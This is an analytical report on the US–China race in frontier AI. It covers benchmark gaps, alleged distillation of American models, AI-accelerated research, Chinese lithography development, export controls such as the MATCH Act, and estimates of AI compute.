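Reports from users fit this pattern. *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that Chinese models were close to Western ones on short, single requests but lost track of information when they had to edit many files or use tools for hours. It estimated that catching up on long programming tasks would take another one to two years. This estimate is rough because the article relies mostly on what developers write online.

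Surge AI, an American company that supplies training data, tested models on tax work in *DAYJOB*, where an attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of the time. The best Chinese result was 1.6%, from a preview of Tencent's Hy4, and Kimi K3 never passed. This strict threshold exaggerates the differences between models, because an almost perfect return counts as a failure. Some American models also did poorly, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passing only 0.8% of the time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the leading American ones, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

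For casual use, the best Chinese and American models are almost equally good. Visitors to the website Arena compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the last week of August 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet ITHome, Claude Fable 5 led with a rating of 1508 and Kimi K3 was tenth with 1489. Under the rating formula, a voter would prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−19/400)), or about 53%. This supports Yao's remark that most consumers cannot tell when a model has improved.

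Public tests also leave out models that labs haven't released. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but they have had less reason to wait. If American companies delay releases for safety, the gap between released models will shrink even though American research has not slowed. In June, Zhipu's chief executive predicted that a GLM model would match Anthropic's Mythos before 2027. UK AISI had tested a preview of Mythos in April, so even if the prediction comes true, Zhipu could match it as much as eight months after that test.

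### How much of the catching up is distillation?

American companies say that Chinese labs follow so closely partly because they train on American models' answers. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called *distillation*. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to reproduce them. This is standard practice when a company owns both models or has permission. DeepSeek, for instance, trained a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its own R1 model and published the result.

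Distillation saves work because the teacher model's developer has already done the trial and error. The teacher's answer to a hard programming problem may show how to break the problem into steps, which the student model would otherwise need long reinforcement learning to discover.

The mathematics may explain why training on a stronger model's answers helps a follower approach that model but not surpass it. Suppose the teacher gives answer y to question x with probability T(y|x), and the student gives it with probability S(y|x). Training on the teacher's answers lowers the average of −log S(y|x) over answers drawn from T. This average is lowest when S equals T, that is, when the student behaves exactly like the teacher. The procedure does not reward the student for giving a better answer than the teacher would.

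A determined lab can get around this by discarding wrong answers, combining several teachers, or following distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for correct answers whether or not the teacher would have got them right. But the lab then has to do its own research for that part of the work, so it loses the advantage of copying. Distillation also involves an unavoidable delay, because a lab cannot train a student on a teacher's answers until it can use the teacher.

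OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek responded during the peer review of its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its training data came from the web and so would have included AI-written text. In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms.

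Outsiders cannot settle who is right, since only the companies have the logs and the training data. But Anthropic's own numbers are evidence against the idea that distillation explains most of China's progress. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet MiniMax has the weakest models of the three on Epoch's index. Its M3, from June 2026, scored 147.8, well behind Kimi K3 and the latest DeepSeek models. The number of exchanges is a crude measure, because a few well-chosen ones may be more useful than millions of others, but a lab evidently needs much more than the outputs of a stronger model.

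If American companies get better at blocking distillation, Chinese labs should fall further behind. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on these labs. The lag grew after July, but this is weak evidence that blocking distillation widened it, because American models were also improving unusually fast at the time.

### Is AI like electric vehicles?

Yao cited electric vehicles as a precedent, and it is a strong one. BYD, a Shenzhen company, sold more fully electric cars than Tesla in 2025. The Economist's *What China will dominate next* (2025) argued that China was also moving towards the lead in self-driving vehicles and new medicines.

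China took the lead in electric cars for several reasons. The switch from petrol engines to batteries meant that Chinese firms did not have to match established carmakers' century of work on engines. The government supported the industry with about $230 billion between 2009 and 2023, according to an estimate by Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. For several years, subsidies went only to cars with batteries from approved makers, nearly all of them Chinese. Two Chinese companies, CATL and BYD, now make more than half of the world's electric-car batteries. Tesla also helped by opening a factory in Shanghai in 2019 and buying from local suppliers. Dozens of Chinese carmakers competed hard on price in the world's largest car market.

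Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. Epoch's scores support this: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu each held the highest Chinese score at some point between December 2025 and July 2026. CAISI had noted the growing depth of the Chinese industry in November 2025. With so many labs trying, one is likely to reproduce any given advance, and because most publish their weights, the others can learn from it.

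Having many competitors is less helpful for getting ahead than for catching up. Dozens of carmakers can each build a factory and sell a decent car, but training the best AI model takes an enormous amount of compute in one place. Dividing a country's limited supply of chips among dozens of labs makes it harder for any one of them to come first.

The larger difference is that Chinese carmakers could win by offering good cars at a lower price, and a car slightly worse than a Tesla could still outsell it. A low price does not help a company build the most advanced model, which is what Li asked about. China also controlled batteries, the most important component of an electric car, but it struggles to make or buy advanced chips, the most important component in AI.

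Chinese labs also rarely have long to catch up with the leading AI model before another replaces it. Carmakers, by contrast, update a model every few years, which gives a rival time to take it apart, copy it and improve on it. Epoch AI found that no AI model since GPT-4 had led its index for much more than three months. If a Chinese lab takes four or five months to match the leader, another American model will usually have replaced it by then.

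The example of electric cars therefore best supports Yao's forecast if AI progress slows. Once everyone knows how to build a very good model and further improvement is expensive, companies would compete on cost and production, where Chinese companies excel. Tang thought in January that returns were diminishing, but American models' gains over the rest of 2026 suggest otherwise.

### What if AI speeds up AI research?

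An AI model can help build the next model, unlike a car, which doesn't help design its successor. If it helps a lot, the lab with the best model also does the fastest research, and labs that follow it might no longer be able to catch up.

Three reports from November 2026 suggest that this has begun. OpenAI said that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR, an American group that tests AI systems, estimates that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. It found this length doubling about every 3.6 months. All the forecasters who wrote an update for the AI Futures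 Project, a forecasting group, think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

The forecast is the weakest evidence of these because it relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single lab. OpenAI's figures are about its own products, and doing half of a researcher's short tasks is much less than doing the whole job, since someone still has to choose the tasks and check the results. METR's trend is the best supported, and it already means that the same delay leaves a larger gap in capability. If Chinese models follow the same curve eight months later, American models can handle tasks 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7, times as long. When the best American model reaches 27 hours, the best Chinese model is at a little under six.

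Whether a follower can keep up depends on three quantities. Let L be the leader's research speed and F the follower's, each in months of ordinary progress per calendar month, and let c be how much easier it is to reproduce a result than to find it. The gap then grows each month by

L − c × F

When both labs work at ordinary speed and copying is no easier than discovering (c = 1), the gap stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that AI doubles the leader's speed (L = 2), while the follower, with weaker AI, speeds up by 30% (F = 1.3). If c is still 1, a follower that starts six months behind would be 14.4 months of progress behind after a year. The gap would stay at six months if copying were about one and a half times as easy as discovering.

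A lead could compound because L may pull further ahead of F. The leader has better AI researchers and more chips to run them on. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. A lab short of compute cannot match that, however good its people are. The leader could also keep its best research models to itself. Rivals could then neither use nor distil them, which would lower c when the follower needed it to be higher.

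But there are good reasons to expect faster diffusion. A lab that falls further behind has more proven ideas to copy, so c tends to rise with the gap, which may be why the Chinese lag has so often returned to between four and nine months. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs and publish papers, and knowing that something works saves a follower from trying things that don't. However fast AI researchers think, they will still need to run experiments, and if each training run still takes weeks on thousands of chips, they will spend much of their time waiting. Chinese labs would also soon have capable AI researchers of their own. If American labs automate research at the end of 2027 and the lag stays at eight months, Chinese labs would do so in the summer of 2028, before the period in Li's question begins.

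Copying quickly seems enough to keep Chinese labs in the race, but it doesn't put them ahead. Once a lab catches up, it has nothing left to copy, so it has to do research faster than its rival to take the lead. If both countries have automated researchers by January 2029, the speed of their research will depend largely on how many each can run, and therefore on its supply of chips.

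## Why does AI depend on lithography, and can China build the machines?

AI depends on lithography because how finely a chipmaker can print patterns largely determines how much computing a chip can do and how much electricity it needs. China cannot buy the machines that print the finest patterns. It began producing an older type of machine in 2026, but it will probably not use that type to make AI chips in large quantities until 2032 or later, just after the period in Yao's forecast.

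### How a machine prints a chip

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The bottom layers form transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculations, and the layers above contain the wires that connect them. Chipmakers go through much the same steps for each layer:

1. They cover the wafer with the material the layer needs, and then with photoresist, a coating that changes chemically when light hits it.
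2. The lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size. Lenses shrink the image and focus it on one small area of the wafer.
3. The machine moves the wafer and prints the same pattern on the next area, until it has covered the whole disc.
4. A chemical bath dissolves the photoresist that the light has hit, and the rest stays behind as a stencil.
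5. An etching machine removes material through the gaps in the stencil. The chipmaker cleans off the remaining photoresist and starts on the next layer.

Each pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it, or wires will miss the transistors they should connect. Engineers call the alignment error *overlay*. Tom's Hardware reports that the current flagship immersion machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market, print 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). ASML's most advanced machines position the wafer to within less than a nanometre, or about four silicon atoms, and correct its position 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*.

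Finer patterns allow more computation per chip by fitting more transistors into a limited area. A lithography machine can expose only about 26 by 33 millimetres at once, which limits the size of a chip. Designers can join several chips in one package, but a chip that already fills this area can hold more transistors only if each one is smaller. Cutting a transistor's length and width by 30% fits about twice as many into the same area (1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ 2).

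Smaller transistors also use less energy. The energy a transistor needs to switch is roughly proportional to C × V², where C is its capacitance (how much charge it must store for each volt) and V is the voltage. If a shrink lowers the capacitance by 30% and lets designers lower the voltage by 10%, each switch takes 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57 times as much energy, so the chip can do about 1.8 times as many operations for the same power. Voltages have fallen much more slowly since the mid-2000s than they did before, so energy efficiency now improves less than density does.

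### How fine a pattern can it print?

Light spreads out as it passes through a small opening, which blurs the image of the mask. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus on the wafer. A wider cone carries more of the fine detail in the pattern. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can improve, such as the photoresist and the shape of the light beam. For evenly spaced lines, k1 cannot go below 0.25 in one exposure, and 0.30 is difficult but workable.

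The two advanced kinds of machine differ mainly in wavelength. *Immersion DUV* machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm. They hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. *EUV* machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, and most have a numerical aperture of 0.33. With k1 at 0.30, the formula gives:

- Immersion DUV: 0.30 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = about 43 nm
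- EUV: 0.30 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = about 12 nm

An EUV machine can therefore print features about 3.5 times finer in each direction than an immersion machine can, so about 12 times as many would fit in the same area. The difference between actual chips is smaller, because chipmakers have ways to print finer patterns with immersion machines.

EUV light is hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so an EUV machine has to keep its light path in a vacuum and use mirrors where older machines use lenses. Lasers produce the light by hitting droplets of molten tin up to 50,000 times a second and turning them into plasma at about 200,000°C, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines. Each one has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese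 DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

### How do DUV machines make 7 nm chips?

A chipmaker can get past the 43 nm limit by making one layer in several rounds, which is called *multipatterning*. In the simplest version, the machine prints every second line, the chipmaker etches those lines, and the machine prints the missing ones in the gaps. Another version needs fewer exposures. The chipmaker prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two narrow walls of film in place of each one. Repeating the process gives four walls for each original line. Further exposures cut the walls to the right lengths.

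If lines and gaps are each 43 nm wide, the pattern repeats every 86 nm. Doubling the number of lines reduces that to 43 nm, and quadrupling it reduces that to about 21 nm. This is fine enough for a "7 nm" chip, because the finest wires on those made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry, repeat about every 40 nm. Despite the name, nothing on such a chip measures 7 nm.

Names such as 7 nm and 5 nm are labels for generations of chipmaking, or process nodes. The number once roughly matched the length of part of the transistor, but companies kept lowering it after it stopped matching. This matters because journalists often describe Chinese machines as able to print 28 nm in one exposure. By the formula, no immersion machine can print a 28 nm line in one exposure. But the finest wires on a 28 nm chip repeat about every 90 nm, so the lines and gaps are about 45 nm wide, just above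 the limit.

Multipatterning takes up machine time. If a layer needs three exposures, a machine that can print 330 wafers an hour finishes that layer on only 110 wafers an hour. A country with few machines therefore finishes even fewer wafers when it uses them to make advanced chips.

Multipatterning also lowers the yield, the share of chips that work, because dirt or misalignment can ruin a chip in each extra round. Suppose it adds 30 rounds. If 99% of the chips come through each round intact, 0.99³⁰, or 74%, still work after all 30. If 98% do, the share falls to 55%. A small difference in alignment accuracy (overlay) between two machines can therefore make a large difference to the cost of a chip.

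TSMC began producing 7 nm chips with immersion machines in 2018. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, later did the same, using ASML machines that China had stockpiled before restrictions took effect, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips this way, but the AI Futures Project reports that its yield was apparently not yet viable. TSMC, which has EUV machines, now makes 2 nm chips.

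### What may China buy?

China has no commercial EUV machines. The United States pressed the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019, and export controls have kept the machines out since. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, but later restrictions covered many advanced models, limited which factories could receive the rest, and cut SMIC off from new immersion machines. Some other Chinese chipmakers can still buy one immersion model, ASML's NXT:1980Di, which was introduced in 2015 and can make 7 nm chips through multipatterning.

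A bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would close this route. It would give allied countries 150 days to align their controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*. If they refused, Washington could impose its own rules on their companies' machines. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reports that this would affect ASML's sales of immersion machines to China, as well as spare parts and servicing for machines already delivered. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the threatened sales at up to $9 billion.

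Congress was still considering the MATCH Act in early December 2026. A committee had approved it in April, and by late November there was a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The wording of the MATCH Act was still under negotiation. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade chief said that allies should agree on controls together rather than have them imposed.

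The servicing ban would probably hurt China sooner than the sales ban, because lithography machines need regular parts and adjustment, and China makes its best AI chips on ASML machines it already owns. ASML argues that a blockade would backfire by speeding up China's development of its own machines. The company has an interest in saying so, since China provides about a fifth of its revenue this year. But the argument has some merit, because a Chinese factory that can get an ASML machine has little reason to use a worse one.

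### China's immersion machines

For most of the past two decades, China's hopes of building its own lithography machines rested on Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002. SMEE has sold machines for packaging finished chips, which is much less demanding than printing transistors. It built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011, but hardly anyone bought it. In 2023, the *Financial Times* quoted a Chinese semiconductor executive as saying that no chipmaker had ever dared to switch on a Chinese-made lithography machine in its factory.

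A newer company, Yuliangsheng, has moved faster. It apparently started in 2022 and is an affiliate of SiCarrier, an equipment maker with close ties to Huawei, the Chinese technology group that designs the country's leading AI chips. Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier. By September 2025, SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng. heise's *7 nanometers* reported that the machine could make 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with several. It could replace some ASML machines, but it would not let China print anything finer than before.

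On 27 July 2026, The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion machines. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group in a story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders. It has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, and shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

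The Information expected about five Chinese machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, so "mass-producing" overstates the output. ASML plans to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The first customers for the Chinese machines are the contract chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory chipmaker CXMT. The MATCH Act names all three and would cut them off from ASML.

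The machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class patterns in one exposure and could reach 7 nm, and in theory 5 nm, through multipatterning. But its maker hasn't published its overlay accuracy or speed, which determine whether multipatterning is economical. Reuters' source said the machine needed further testing and was far from matching ASML's models. After ASML's shares fell sharply on the news, JP Morgan analysts wrote that building a handful of machines is different from building ones that work reliably over thousands of wafer runs.

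Reports since July agree that Chinese factories are testing the machines but differ on how many there are. On 29 July, Reuters described the deliveries as still to come. The next day, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. In September, the *Financial Times* gave Yuliangsheng's target as 12 by the end of the year, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China’s development of an ASML alternative*. Both figures may refer to the same production line, since the two companies share staff and an address. Techzine adds that SMIC is using multipatterning to make 7 nm-level chips on the machine it is testing, which would be an important step if the yield is reasonable.

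The *Financial Times* also found that Huawei now coordinates the whole effort. It invests in the suppliers and helps get their machines into factories, including its own. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that nobody in China had filled this role before. A chipmaker loses money while it debugs an unproven machine, so someone has to persuade it to try one.

As Stanciuc's title suggests, Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Other critical parts come from Japan. Unofficial channels may supply enough lenses for five machines, but probably not for a hundred. In November, SMEE claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its own wafer-printing machines were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's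 lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That category includes simpler machines for older chips as well as immersion machines, so the claim is weak evidence about 7 nm. If the lens is in the remaining 10%, a foreign government can still stop production.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The Chinese government runs the project, apparently with a lot of help from Huawei. Its engineers used parts from old ASML machines, from ASML's suppliers (bought second-hand by intermediaries), and from Japan's Canon and Nikon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and rebuild them, with bonuses for success. Former ASML employees work there under false names, and people in the project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without them.

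The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December. Reuters gave the government's target for working chips as 2028 and said people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A later Reuters story in Gulf Daily News, about the summit where Yao spoke, repeated the 2030 date. The optics seem to be a particular weakness. TechSpot relays a source's view that a Chinese institute got EUV light through a working optical system in early 2025 but was still several steps behind Zeiss in accuracy and consistency.

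A first working chip in 2030 would not give AI companies a supply of chips. Commercial production with EUV started in 2019, 13 years after ASML shipped its first demonstration machines in 2006.

### When could China produce chips at scale?

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project and The Substrate wrote the most detailed public forecast of when China could build its own lithography machines. It concerns large-scale commercial production, which they think matters much more than a first machine or a first chip. They estimate dates for immersion machines that make 7 nm chips and for EUV machines that make 5 nm chips, using two methods based on ASML's history for each.

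One method compares how long whole industries take to develop. The first DUV research machine reached a chip factory in 1988, and TSMC started making 7 nm chips 30 years later, in 2018. If China's effort began with SMEE in 2002, the same interval gives 2032. Another starting point is 1991, when ASML shipped its first DUV machine, 27 years before TSMC's 7 nm production. SMEE sold a comparable machine in 2011, which gives 2038. For EUV, an American research consortium began commercial development in 1997, and TSMC was using the technology to make 5 nm chips 23 years later. China's effort could have started in 2015, when a national plan made EUV a goal, or around 2021, when Huawei became heavily involved.

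The other method compares Chinese prototypes with older ASML machines. By this estimate, Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype was about as advanced as ASML's immersion machines of 2007. ASML needed eight more years to ship the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC took three more to start 7 nm production. The method matches the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's EUV demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which came 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production.

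| Milestone | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips on immersion DUV | Industries | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| 7 nm chips on immersion DUV | Machines | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| 5 nm chips on EUV | Industries | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| 5 nm chips on EUV | Machines | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

The paper calls these base rates, meaning starting points to adjust in light of other evidence. They come from the history of a single company, so the agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems.

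The comparison of industries seems the weaker method. It uses SMEE to represent China, but Yuliangsheng had an immersion machine in testing about three years after it started, while SMEE still had none on the market after two decades. It also counts all the years from 1988 to 2018 as time the technology required. Chipmakers spent much of that time selling the generations in between and had no use for a 7 nm machine in 2005, whereas China knows which machine it wants and has customers waiting for it.

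### Reasons to expect it earlier or later

China can skip approaches that ASML tried and abandoned, such as using liquid xenon instead of tin as the source of EUV light, because the approach that worked is now public. China can also hire ASML's former staff, steal its secrets (Chinese hackers have broken into the company several times) and take apart the machines it has imported. Money is less of a constraint than it was for ASML, which had to convince suppliers that EUV would be profitable. The third phase of China's main state chip fund aims to invest $48 billion, and lithography is one of its explicit targets.

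AI could speed up the work too. It can already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and better simulations might replace some physical tests. The authors treat this as a large uncertainty. Other forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, the history of engineering without such help may be a poor guide to the 2030s. But someone would still have to polish the mirrors, build the machines and run wafers through them for months.

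Several things could make China slower than ASML was, and a delay in any one part delays the whole machine. ASML worked closely with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, the world's best chipmakers, which could tell whether a fault came from the lithography machine or from another step. Chinese chipmakers have less experience, and export controls keep them from buying some of the etching, deposition and measuring machines they would need for testing. ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf were world leaders in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV, while many of China's suppliers have grown out of university projects. China also makes less than 1% of the photoresist it needs even for DUV machines and has barely started research on the kind for EUV.

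For immersion DUV, the reasons to expect an earlier date look stronger. SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips on ASML machines, so China may need less than the three years that passed between the NXT:1980Di and TSMC's 7 nm production. For EUV, China lacks both the machine and experience using one, and its suppliers' weakness matters more.

### Did the July news refute the forecast?

The July reports that production had started and the AI Futures Project's forecast from a month earlier, which put commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s, can both be correct. The forecast was about making 7 nm chips in large quantities, while the reports were about the first few machines, which still needed testing and are best suited to 28 nm chips. ChinaTechNews.com nevertheless presented the start of production as an embarrassment for the project.

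The authors had already accounted for Yuliangsheng's aim of mass production in 2027, and they expected its machine to resemble the NXT:1950i, which ASML introduced in 2009. If a machine of that standard went into production in 2026, China is a year ahead of their assumption. The NXT:1980Di came six years after the NXT:1950i, and TSMC's 7 nm production came nine years after it. Adding these intervals to 2026 gives 2032 to 2035, compared with the authors' original 2033 to 2036.

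One year is a small change, but the news is also encouraging for China because SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT are due to run real wafers through domestic machines, which is how engineers improve them. The paper had named chipmakers' willingness to use these machines as one of the most important things to watch. If the three companies keep ordering them after the trials, that will be better evidence of progress than any announcement from a manufacturer.

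The milestone also omits a useful intermediate stage. Only some layers of a 7 nm chip need the finest patterns, so a factory could print the coarser layers on Chinese machines and save its ASML machines for the rest. This would increase its output of AI chips before any Chinese machine could print the finest patterns.

### Are the optimists right?

In March 2026, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction need not conflict with the AI Futures Project's much later dates, because ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial for 13 years. His DUV prediction is bolder, mainly because he expects the machines to be "fully" domestic. After July, it looks quite likely that China could have a working immersion machine of its own by 2030, but replacing the Zeiss lenses and Japanese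 parts may take longer.

An analyst at the bank UBS was less impressed, and in September he put China at about the stage ASML had reached in 2004, the year it shipped its first immersion machine. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, which reported his estimate, suggests that this could change in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031, as Chinese companies produce immersion machines in quantity and chipmakers start to use them. ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind.

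A group of leading Chinese academics and executives proposed targets for the country's five-year plan, which runs to 2030. They called for stable production of 14 nm chips and a trial line for 7 nm chips made entirely with Chinese equipment. People with a stake in the programme would normally lean towards optimism, yet they proposed only a trial line for 7 nm chips by 2030.

To make 7 nm chips at scale on its own machines by the end of 2030, near the end of Yao's period, China would have to do in four years what took ASML and its customers six to nine years. It would have to move 1.5 to 2.25 times as fast as they did, which is possible given how much it can copy, but less likely than not. EUV would require China to move about 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast from its 2025 prototype, with worse suppliers. That is very unlikely, because the prototype has yet to make a chip.

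If output doubled every year after 2027, China would build 40 machines in 2028 and 80 in 2029. That would bring its total by the end of 2029 to 145, only slightly more than ASML expects to ship in 2026. They would still be a large addition to the roughly 180 DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024, if they ran nearly as fast and as accurately.

A new machine also takes time to affect AI. A chipmaker needs months to qualify it, and a wafer takes more months to pass through the factory. Someone then has to install the chips in a data centre, and a lab has to train a model on them. A machine that arrives in mid-2030 would probably contribute nothing to the best model of January 2031. To matter much for Yao's forecast, Chinese machines would have to be making AI chips in quantity by about 2029, three years before the earliest date in the table.

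## How much computing power can China get without new lithography machines?

A Chinese company could lead AI by 2031 without a breakthrough in lithography, because it can also buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips. But the United States has roughly nine times as much AI compute as China, and most of the quick ways to close that gap depend on US government decisions.

### How large is the gap?

Researchers usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and a chip that does arithmetic half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. This leaves out memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates how well Chinese chips perform.

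Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025. That is about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million. The smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so if the estimate of roughly 1.3 million for the rest is right, China had between 1.6 million and 2.9 million H100 equivalents.

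In October 2026, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* put the American advantage in compute at nine to one. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December by the American research firm Rhodium Group, forecasts a gap of six or seven to one in 2027 unless Washington tightens its controls. Rhodium's figure may be lower because it compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

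The gap between the largest single sites is wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images of its cooling units. A data centre has to remove the heat its chips produce, so the type, size and number of coolers show roughly how much power the chips can draw. Cottier and Bye excluded one group of buildings with too few coolers for AI servers. They checked the others for signs of use, such as vapour above a cooling tower or coloured smears where fans were turning. They then inferred from Huawei's past sales which chips probably filled each building, allowing four months between sale and use.

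Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or be slightly larger. *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, after another building opens.

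In January, Lin Junyang estimated the American advantage in computing power at ten to a hundred times. The ratio between the national totals is just below that range, and the ratio between the two sites, 14, is near the bottom of it. A hundredfold gap is too high for the compute each country has now, but it is closer to correct for what China can make entirely by itself.

The amount of compute China needs to catch up is also growing. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a ninefold gap equals about 22 months of growth (log 9 ÷ log 3.3 = 1.84 years). Chinese models have mostly trailed American ones by four to nine months, so Chinese labs must have made up for much of their chip shortage through efficiency, copying or compute rented abroad.

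### More chips from the machines China has

China's chipmakers can keep making 7 nm-class chips on the ASML machines they already own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output would equal 23 million H100s in computing power, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Huawei makes roughly four-fifths of China's AI compute, so including rivals such as Cambricon would not change the comparison much.

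One limit is yield. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. If D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area, the yield is roughly

e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² smartphone chips work. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400 mm² pieces of silicon would work, and 18% of 665 mm² pieces. This is probably why Huawei built its newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two pieces of about 400 mm², whereas the 910C used two of about 665 mm². The smaller pieces waste less of each wafer but have less room for transistors. The Ascend 950 does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as an H100.

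Memory is currently the tighter limit. When a model writes an answer, its chips have to read its parameters from memory again for each new token. Manufacturers speed this up with *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Suppose a model is answering one user and has to read 50 gigabytes for each token. It can write at most 80 tokens a second if its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, and at most 32 if its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second.

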